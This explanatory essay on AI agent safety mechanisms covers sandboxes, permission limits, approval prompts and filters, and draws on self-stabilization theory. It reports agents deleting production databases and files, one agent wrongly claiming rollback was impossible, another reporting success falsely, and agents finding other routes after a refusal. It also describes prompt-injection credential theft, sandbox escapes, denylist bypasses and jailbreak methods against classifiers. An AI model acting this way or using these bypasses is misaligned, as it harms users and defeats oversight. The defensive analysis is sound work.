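# Confining and restorative safety mechanisms for deployed AI systems

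## What does it mean to confine an AI system, and what does it mean to restore it?

Safety mechanisms for deployed AI systems fall into two broad groups. A *confining mechanism* limits in advance what a system can reach, do or output, to keep it in a safe condition. Examples are a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), a rule requiring a person's approval for certain actions, and a filter that blocks certain outputs. A *restorative mechanism* detects that the system has left its safe condition and acts to bring it back, for instance by discarding an output and generating another, or by restoring a database from a backup.

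Computer scientists had a mathematical theory of this distinction by the 1970s. It now matters in practice to AI developers because of *agents*. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a database client, and reading the results. The model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, assembles the model's context (the text the model receives at each step), runs the tools the model calls, applies the limits and stores the state.

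### A shop, an agent and a deletion

The owner of a small online shop might, for example, have a coding agent maintain it. The agent can change the shop's code repository and its database of customers and orders, and it can call the payment and email services. On an ordinary day, it might read a complaint about a wrong price, find the faulty line of code, edit it, run the tests and publish the fix. Each step takes one or more *tool calls*.

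The *state* of this system includes the model's context, the files in the repository, every row in the database, and things outside the shop's computers, such as charges on customers' cards and messages in their inboxes. A *safe state* is one that meets the stated safety requirements. The shop might require, for example, that every paid order has a row in the database and that no customer pays twice.

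Now suppose the owner asks the agent to delete the test orders left over from a trial of the checkout page. The agent writes a command to delete every order with no shipping charge, which includes the test orders but also 4,000 real orders from a week of free delivery.

In one version of the story, the harness connects to the database through an account that can read, add and edit orders but cannot delete them. The command fails with a permission error, and the agent has to ask a person. The limit blocks all deletions, so it works without anyone knowing that the command was wrong, but it would also have stopped a correct clean-up.

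In another version, there is no such limit, and the command deletes the 4,000 orders. Ten minutes later, a scheduled job compares the orders table with the payment provider's records and finds thousands of payments without orders. It suspends the agent and restores the database to a *checkpoint*, a copy saved before the task began. This brings the orders back, but the shop was in an unsafe state for those ten minutes. A customer looking up one of the orders would have found nothing, the warehouse may have skipped some parcels, and somebody still has to deal with orders that arrived after the checkpoint.

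Real cases are similar. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agent mishaps. Its entries include cases where an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and where one attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, the live one that a business runs on. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data. According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, the company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds.

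In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and got the data back. The freeze did not confine the agent in the sense used here, because it was an instruction that nothing enforced, and the agent could still delete the database.

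### Detectors and their errors

The rescue of the 4,000 orders depended on the job that compared orders with payments. That job is a *detector*, meaning whatever judges that a state or an output is unsafe. A detector can be a trained classifier, a ten-line script, a human reviewer or the agent itself. Two numbers describe it:

- *miss rate* = unsafe cases that raise no alarm ÷ all unsafe cases
- *false alarm rate* = safe cases that raise an alarm ÷ all safe cases

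A classifier's false alarm rate and miss rate are easy to misread together because their denominators differ. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is an example. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as mass file deletion, before the call runs (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic has since made this mode the default on four of its subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the model had gone beyond what the user wanted. That miss rate represents about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

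Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a month, ten of which would do damage. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten and let two through, and it would also stop about 40 harmless calls. Five in six alarms would be false, even though it would stop well under one percent of harmless calls, because harmless calls are so much more common.

A designer can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attempts, or the reverse. According to gu-log, Anthropic's two-stage classifier raised false alarms on 8.5% of real calls with only its first stage, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

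Error rates also depend heavily on the test cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment whose designers placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and stopped 22 of 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). According to the summary, this does not contradict the 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of action. The shop's owner should probably worry more about the harder test, because telling test orders from free-delivery orders requires the kind of close distinction that the classifier handled badly.

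An agent can be particularly bad at detecting its own failures. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new directory. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded. It then tried to move each file into the missing directory, which destroyed the files one by one. When it listed the old directory and found it empty, it reported that this stage was complete, although the directory would have been empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed. Vanlightly doubts that an agent so mistaken about the state of the files should attempt the repair.

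### Closure and convergence

The two kinds of mechanism have a compact mathematical description. Let *S* be the set of safe states.

A confining mechanism aims at **closure**: if the system is in *S* and takes any permitted step, it is still in *S*.

A restorative mechanism aims at **convergence**, which means that the system reaches *S* within a time *T* when it starts from any state in *R*, a wider set that contains *S*.

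Closure is a claim about every permitted step, so it is easy to overstate. The database account in the example cannot delete orders, but it can edit them, so a bad command could still overwrite 4,000 rows with blanks. To show that the limit keeps the shop in *S*, one must also check the edits. A filter that misses some damaging calls gives an even weaker guarantee. If it misses 17% of them, and its misses are independent, the chance that it stops ten in a row is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 16%.

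The size of *R* and the length of *T* matter for convergence. In the shop, *R* contains the states in which the database is damaged but the checkpoint is intact. If the agent can also delete the checkpoint, some of its mistakes will take the system out of *R*, and it will not be able to recover. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports a near miss of this kind. When the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The files were recovered only because Claude could not reach the version history kept by the storage service Dropbox.

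The time *T* must include detecting the problem and deciding what to do, as well as the repair. Because a detector can miss problems, a realistic guarantee is probabilistic. For example, it might state that from *R*, the system returns to *S* within *T* in 95% of cases.

Both properties come from the theory of self-stabilizing systems, which Edsger Dijkstra founded in 1974. His example was a ring of computers that pass a token around, where exactly one computer must hold the token at any time. A fault might leave two tokens in the ring. No single machine can detect this, because each can check only its neighbours. Dijkstra found local rules that bring the ring from any starting arrangement to one with a single token, and then keep it that way. The *Self-Stabilization Bibliography* traces the accepted original definition to this work and notes that the definition was tied to particular protocols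 and an abstract machine. More general definitions followed, notably from Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda in 1993.

*Fault Masking in Tri-redundant Systems* gives the general form. A condition *P* is closed if every transition that starts where *P* is true also ends where *P* is true. A system is *P*-stabilizing if *P* is closed and every possible run reaches a state where *P* is true. A self-stabilizing system therefore has both properties, and its *R* is the set of all states. The deadline *T* is a practical addition, because the classical definition requires only that the system reach such a state in finitely many steps, which may take too long for a shop with customers waiting.

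Arora and Kulkarni, in *Detectors and Correctors*, showed that the two properties closely match two kinds of component. Their example is a program that reads a value from memory, where the entry it needs may be missing. One version reads only after checking that the entry is there. It never returns a wrong value, though it may never return anything. They call this *fail-safe* tolerance, and it needs only a *detector*. Another version fetches the missing entry while the read continues. It may return a wrong value for a while but eventually returns the right one. They call this *nonmasking* tolerance, and it needs a *corrector*, a component that detects a violated condition and makes it true again, such as rollback. A program with *masking* tolerance never goes wrong and also finishes its work, and it contains both a detector and a corrector.

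Both mechanisms protected the shop, but each had a drawback. With the permission limit, the orders were never in danger, but the clean-up did not get done. The rollback fixed the shop's error, but only after ten minutes.

### What the theory takes for granted

These results rely on several things that an AI deployment lacks. The first is that *S* is an exact condition on a program's variables, such as "Every paid order has a row in the database." "No email misleads a customer" is a sensible safety requirement, but nobody can write it as a formula over the contents of a database, so someone or something has to judge each email.

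That would matter less if the judge were reliable. Arora and Kulkarni define a detector as a component that signals a condition only when it holds, and that eventually signals the condition if it persists. A detector therefore has no false alarms and no permanent misses, and no classifier for agent actions comes close to meeting that standard.

They also start from a given class of faults, written as actions that disturb the program's variables. A designer can use that class to work out how far faults can push the system, and then build a corrector that covers that range. An agent with a command line can issue any command the machine accepts, including ones that no designer thought of. The shop's owner therefore has no complete list of faults and only a rough idea of how large *R* has to be. Some of the damage may also be in places that no program can rewrite, such as a customer's memory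 of an email.

The assumption that seems to me easiest to overlook is that faults eventually stop.

Arora and Kulkarni assume a finite number of faults, because no program can guarantee progress if faults never stop. But rolling back the shop's database does not remove the cause of the deletion. If the harness then gives the agent the same request with the same context, the agent may well write the same command again.

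So closure and convergence are not guaranteed for a deployed agent, but they are still useful as targets. The owner can measure closure by how often a permitted step leads out of *S*, and convergence by how often and how fast the system gets back.

### Three levels of constraint

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation work with a similar scheme, and theirs separates two situations that "restoring" runs together. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Their method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from *hazards*: states of the system that lead to losses if conditions around it are bad enough. Each hazard gives rise to three constraints:

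1. The system must not enter the hazardous state.
2. If it does enter, there must be a way to return it to a safe state.
3. If losses have occurred, there must be a way to return it to a safe state and recover from those losses.

One of their hazards is an agent with more permissions than its task requires. Suppose the shop's agent received deletion rights for last week's clean-up and still has them today, when its task is to correct a price. Under the first constraint, an agent may hold only the minimum permissions for its current task, so the rights should have ended with the clean-up. Under the second, something must detect and revoke the extra rights before the agent can use them. Under the third, which applies once the agent has used them and done harm, the company must find the unauthorised actions, cut the agent back to minimal permissions and repair what it changed. The repair includes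 revoking any credentials the agent derived, removing accounts it created and restoring altered settings.

The deletion story leaves out the middle level. There the shop went from safe to damaged in one step, while here it spends a week in a hazardous state in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Revoking the spare rights restores the system if *S* excludes excess permissions. If *S* is only about the data, the system never left *S*, and revoking the rights just tightens its confinement. A claim that a mechanism confines or restores a system therefore needs to specify *S*.

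The second constraint also requires the correction to arrive before the agent acts. Carlucci and colleagues put the delay between an interaction and its human review at around 30 minutes, where companies have published a figure. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so human review on that schedule can start a recovery but cannot prevent a loss of that kind. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and had no operational data on how often the hazards they describe occur, so their paper is best read as a list of requirements for a system.

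### Names, and a test for borderline cases

"Confining" and "restorative" are descriptive labels, not established terms. The usual terms in the literature are "containment" and "guardrails" for confining mechanisms, and "recovery" and "rollback" for restorative ones. Vanlightly prefers "remediation" for repair, and Arora and Kulkarni would call much of it "correction". The everyday words are imprecise, especially "guardrail", which can mean almost any safety feature of a product.

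A restorative mechanism needs to detect a departure from *S* that has already happened, and it changes the state afterwards. Checking for these two properties classifies most of the doubtful cases.

A filter that blocks actions, such as the auto mode classifier, is a confining mechanism, though it can make errors. It can look restorative because it contains a detector, but it evaluates a *proposed* action while the system is still in *S*, so there is no departure to repair.

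A filter that triggers a retry, by contrast, can be restorative. Suppose the agent drafts a reply to a customer and includes another customer's home address. The filter flags the draft, and the harness deletes it and has the model write a new one, a procedure known as *resampling*. If the draft counts as part of the state, the mechanism is restorative, because the harness replaced an unsafe output after the filter detected it. It restores very little, though, since the draft never left the harness. The same classifier may block actions elsewhere, so whether a mechanism is restorative depends on what the harness does after the classifier flags something.

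The stop button is a confining mechanism, even though the owner presses it only after detecting a departure, such as orders vanishing. It prevents further steps but doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, so it leaves the system in whatever state it has reached, which can be a bad one. Carlucci and colleagues list failures that include a stop command that arrives after the harmful output, processes that keep running after the agent that started them has ended, and an interruption between the destructive and constructive halves of an operation. For example, if the shop's agent is replacing the orders table and has removed the old table but not yet created the new one, pressing the button leaves the shop with no orders table.

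By contrast, a scheduled reset, such as a nightly rebuild of the agent's test environment, changes the state without detecting anything. One can think of it as a restorative mechanism whose detector raises the alarm every night, with a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%. This is acceptable for a test environment, where a needless rebuild takes a few minutes, but on the live database each needless rollback would erase a day of real orders.

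## How do sandboxes, permission limits and filters confine a system?

Confining mechanisms differ most in what enforces them. An operating system or virtual machine enforces a sandbox, so code in the sandbox cannot open files outside it, whatever the model writes. A permission limit relies on software, and sometimes a person, to check each request against a rule. A filter relies on a classifier's estimate of whether text or an action is harmful.

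Anthropic's 2026 engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, separates controls on the environment, which limit what an agent can do, from system prompts, classifiers and training, which "shape only what the agent tends to do". An instruction such as the code freeze in the Replit case belongs to the second, weaker group. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that safety rules in an agent's instruction files depend entirely on the model following them, so later text in the context can override them.

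### Sandboxes

If the shop's agent ran directly on the owner's laptop with the owner's permissions, its commands could reach the owner's tax records and saved passwords as easily as they could reach the shop's code. A sandbox limits what those commands can reach, and engineers build sandboxes in several ways.

The lightest kind of sandbox is a process sandbox, in which the operating system restricts a single program and everything that program starts. A *container* gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that carries out every file and network operation. A flaw in the kernel or in the container software can therefore let the program escape. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the layer that separates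 the virtual machine from the host.

Container flaws are a practical concern. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) confirmed a flaw in a widely used container runtime that let a crafted container reach the host's files. Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, whose designers planted known kinds of weakness in containers and found that capable frontier models could locate and exploit them.

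Anthropic uses a different design in each of its three main agent products:

- When Claude runs code in the chat product claude.ai, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. The container uses gVisor, an extra layer that handles most requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Little can go wrong for the user, but the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot touch the user's files.
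- Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, because a coding agent is of limited use without files, a command line and a network. It launched with free reading and a request for approval before every write, command or network connection. Anthropic later added a process sandbox that allows writes inside the project folder and blocks the network by default.
- Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge a shell command. Its code runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder that the user selects.

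Anthropic also loosened Cowork's confinement to make it more reliable. The whole agent first ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user had no working agent to help fix it. Anthropic then moved the loop that drives the model outside the machine and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the code can reach.

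The shop's agent needs files, network connections and credentials, so a sealed sandbox would be useless. Each kind of access is an opening in the sandbox and has its own controls.

*File mounts* make chosen folders visible inside the sandbox. Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The shop's owner could mount the code repository read-write and the product photographs read-only, and leave the backups unmounted so that no command from inside the sandbox can destroy them. The no-delete mode still allows overwriting, as the shop's database account did. If software checks a file path before working out where its links lead, a link in a permitted folder can give access to a forbidden one.

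A *network allowlist* lists the destinations that code may contact and blocks the rest. Anthropic explains in its introduction to Claude Code's sandbox that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out any secret it can read. It could also escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access were not limited.

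Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. In Cowork, the user's passwords and keys stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives only a session token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can revoke separately. The shop could similarly use a *proxy*, a program that relays requests, to add the payment provider's key after a request leaves the sandbox. The agent could then use the payment service but could not leak the key.

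In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes would find no mismatch. According to Anthropic, only limits on file access and outgoing traffic are effective in this situation.

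### What an allowlist grants

Anthropic at first treated Cowork's allowlist as a list of permitted destinations. The list had to include Anthropic's own API, because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside researcher then reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents through that API to someone else's account. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on the list.

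Anthropic concluded that a designer who adds a destination to an allowlist also allows every function that anyone can reach there. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes a request to the interface only if the request carries that machine's own session token.

The shop has the same problem with its payment provider. The agent needs to look up charges, so the owner lets it connect to the provider's address. But the same address may accept requests to issue refunds, create payment links and change the bank account that receives the shop's money. To allow only lookups, the owner needs a proxy that distinguishes between these functions, or a key that the provider limits to reading.

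Custom proxies also carry risk. In Anthropic's experience, the established components (hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's filters) did not fail, but its own custom proxy did. An owner with a choice should therefore probably prefer the provider's restricted key, because it requires no new code in the shop.

Isolation also hides activity from the people who are supposed to monitor it. Many companies run *endpoint detection and response* software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork appears to that software as a single opaque process, because the isolation that confines Claude also blocks the monitoring. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. The shop's owner can recover some visibility by logging what crosses the sandbox's boundary, such as every request through the proxy and every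 change to the database.

### Permission limits

A sandbox limits where code runs, and permission limits restrict what the code may do with the resources it can reach. The guiding principle is *least privilege*, which means a program should hold only the rights its task requires. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to the live database.

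How well a rule confines an agent depends greatly on where it applies. Many users write *denylists* of forbidden commands, but there are usually many ways to write a command with the same effect. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a system in which a language model proposes ways around a denylist and a sandbox tests whether they work. Its developers tried it on 1,709 real denylists from GitHub, and between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A database account without deletion rights avoids this weakness, because the database blocks the deletion however the agent phrases the command.

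Permissions should also expire. The shop's agent in the earlier example still had deletion permissions a week after its clean-up. Santos-Grueiro (2026) named this problem in *Lingering Authority* and designed a system, PORTICO, to prevent it. Each task has a written contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, those it may request later, and the events that end each grant. When PORTICO grants a request, it issues a handle that works only for that grant. Once an event ends the grant, such as a test passing, PORTICO removes the handle from the tools it offers the model and rejects any later use of it.

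Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed the tasks equally well. After the grants had closed, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse them, and the other version allowed all ten. The test shows that revocation works, and revocation did not reduce task success there. The test did not measure how often agents reuse old permissions in ordinary work. It also did not evaluate the contract itself, and a contract that grants too much would let PORTICO permit too much.

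A system can enforce permissions before any code runs. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each action as a small program, and a compiler checks that the program uses only the tools and data available at that point. The compiler accepts or rejects the action as a whole, so a rejected action changes nothing. With a capable model, the agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks on a benchmark for tool-using agents, about the same as an ordinary agent. This suggests that such checks need not make an agent much less useful.

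### Human approval

Some decisions do not fit a fixed rule, so the harness pauses and asks for approval. For example, the owner may want the agent to issue refunds but want to review the large ones first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares existing approval designs: some products ask about each action, some ask once about a whole plan, and some ask only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary.

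People who answer many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic reported in its containment account that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and gave a figure of 97% in a later post from August 2026. These figures are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if ten in 10,000 were damaging.

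Planting dangerous commands is a better test. For the August post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 89% of cases. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

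Anthropic sells the product that did better here. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may well be more careful with their own projects. But low stakes alone do not explain the decline within a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found similar evidence in ordinary work by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The study supports the idea of fatigue but doesn't prove it, because better code from the agents could produce the same pattern.

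The content of approval prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

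People object when they can judge what they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic's August figures, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the plans were presumably rejected over taste, not safety. But the shop's owner would have had a fair chance to think of the free-delivery week if shown a plan to "delete all orders with no shipping charge", and might not have if shown only the raw database command.

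*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues from simulations of fatigue that reducing permission prompts is an improvement only if the important ones remain. One way to choose which prompts to keep is to ask only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added a process sandbox.

Software cannot make up for a reviewer's careless decision. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system with mathematically proved components. The system checks that an approval exists and that the agent has not already used it, but the proof does not cover whether the reviewer judged correctly.

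### Filters on text

A filter can check what goes into a model, what comes out, or what an agent is about to do. The best-documented filters on text are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They guard against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information it would otherwise refuse to give. The classifiers mainly target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

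*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which Anthropic built from a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic used this document to generate synthetic training examples, then trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model produced it. Anthropic reports that the success rate on a set of synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

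In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that got past this pair. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the prompt. The new version therefore uses an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. On its own, this classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the researchers put a check that uses much less compute in front of it.

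The cheap check is a *linear probe*. While a language model generates text, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to score how harmful the exchange looks. This costs almost nothing, because the activations already exist. The probe smooths its score over neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words), so that a single odd word does not block an answer. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

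*final score* = 0.55 × *probe score* + 0.45 × *classifier score*

Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, alongside the live product. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the model's computation.

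The final system has no single block rate that corresponds to the earlier 4.4% figure. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, and combining it with a small classifier lowered the rate further. Paid attackers then made about 198,000 attempts on the complete system in about 1,736 hours of work. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found no attack that worked on all eight.

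The improvement is clearest in the amount of computation required. The main comparison gives refusal rates of 0.05% for the final system and 0.38% for the older design, but Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. A version with two stages but no probe refused 0.036%, fewer than the final system. On security, one success in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the older design. But with only one success, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand.

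These are good results for a filter, but it only makes a successful attack less likely. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage version without the probe, and an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than one who tries once.

The balance between misses and false alarms also shifts with each new model. Anthropic says it released Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier so that people could use the model while the company kept working on a more precise classifier. Blocked requests went to another model. When Anthropic changed a different set of Fable 5 safeguards in June 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might temporarily see more false positives.

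### Filters on actions

For the shop, a filter on tool calls matters more than one on weapons questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a filter, a classifier that checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. File reads and searches run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, because version control keeps the old text.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach it. But without the tool results, the classifier cannot check where the agent got a detail. If the agent deletes "job 123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

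Auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks for a tidier code contribution has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

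A filter can also make decisions that a hard enforcement point carries out. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts *system calls*, the requests through which a program asks the kernel to open a file or a connection. When its fixed rules do not cover a request, a language model judges whether the request is safe and necessary for the task. A denied request never takes effect, and a program inside the sandbox cannot bypass the kernel. But the model can still misjudge a request and permit one that is unsafe or unnecessary.

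### Every effect must pass the barrier

Any barrier, hard or soft, confines only the effects that go through it, so every access must go through it. Security engineers call this requirement *complete mediation*. It is one of three classic properties of a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access to a protected resource. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies all three to agents: every tool call must pass through the monitor, the agent must not be able to alter the monitor, and the monitor must be simple enough to analyse and test.

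The shop shows why the first property is hard to achieve. The owner has removed deletion rights from the agent's database account. The agent could still delete data by committing a migration to the repository, where the publishing software would run it with full rights. It might also find the delete button on the shop's administration page. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way when they meet a refusal, so this can happen without ill intent.

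A barrier has to cover every interface that can produce the effect it is meant to prevent. *CONTINUITY* (2026) tested a system with one direct path deliberately left open. The forbidden effect occurred even though every check on the normal path worked correctly.

Counting the paths can reveal that some are unmediated. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' tool calls from the operating system's kernel. Its author first reported 123 paths, all mediated, but withdrew that claim after a new measurement found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated.

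Some designs need no list. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a setup in which the kernel refuses every network connection from a tool except one to the checking program, so a forgotten network route fails by default. It also includes an automatic search for code that bypasses the check. The search cannot follow calls that a program constructs while running, so it helps mainly against accidental bypasses.

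A safeguard can also fail by taking effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. An attacker's code could therefore run before the user had a chance to refuse. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading those settings.

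Organisations can also leave a whole channel unfiltered. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months, so the classifiers could not block anything in those chats, however accurate they were.

The requirement that an agent be unable to alter its monitor also fails in practice. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input. An attacker who takes over the part of the program that processes this input therefore also gains control of file access. Safeguards inside a model have a similar weakness. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that further training can remove them, while controls on the platform around the model can persist.

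### Harm within granted permissions

Even if the owner closes every gap, the agent can still set the price of a £40 lamp to £4, and the shop will then sell lamps at a loss. The sandbox, the database account and the proxy can all work as designed and still allow this, because the agent has permission to edit prices as part of its job.

A barrier compares an action with a rule, so it cannot stop an action that the rule allows but the owner does not want. *Kairos* (2026) explains why better rules cannot fully solve this. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must decide when the agent proposes an action, using what has happened so far. But whether the owner wants the action often depends on an intention that nobody wrote down in advance. The monitor will therefore refuse some legitimate work, let through some harmful actions, or both.

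Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying within the permitted workspace. According to Rashidi, one group of researchers measured harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access-control papers in his survey addresses this problem.

Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result, which is the subject of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). The shop's agent might export customer addresses to a file for a delivery report, and later publish the folder that contains the file. Each step is routine on its own, so a monitor that checks one step at a time would allow both.

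The owner can tighten the rules, for instance by requiring approval for any price change above 20%. That would catch the £4 lamp, but it would also delay every half-price sale until someone approved it, and a wrong change of 15% would still go through.

### What confinement costs, and what it buys

Each kind of barrier makes a system somewhat less useful. A filter blocks some harmless requests, and an approval prompt takes up somebody's time. According to Anthropic's account of auto mode, a sandbox must be configured for each new capability, and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

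But a tight boundary can make an agent more useful overall, because it lets people relax their oversight of what happens inside it. Anthropic offers a ready-made development container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without approval for each action. The shop's owner could give the agent a copy of the repository and a database of invented orders, and let it work all night. If it deleted every order in that database, no real orders would be lost, so nobody would need to intervene during the night.

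The reply works best for tasks that the agent can finish inside the sandbox. An agent can test a new checkout page there, but a refund has to reach a real bank and an email has to reach a real customer. The sandbox does not make those actions safer, so people should focus the attention it saves on the points where work leaves the sandbox. For auto mode, Anthropic similarly recommends that people still review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

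## What does discarding an unsafe output and sampling again achieve?

When a filter blocks an output, the harness can refuse the request, ask a person, or have the model try again. Trying again can work, since the same prompt can produce an unsafe answer on one attempt and a safe one on the next. This happens because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

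If a rare slip led the shop's agent to put another customer's address in a draft reply, a second draft will probably be fine. But if the harness has loaded the wrong customer's record into the context, nearly every draft will contain the wrong address. In both cases, the harness detects only that a draft was blocked.

### Redrawing an answer or a tool call

The simplest method discards the whole answer and generates another from the same prompt. It works with any model, but each try requires generating a full answer, and the user has to wait for the check.

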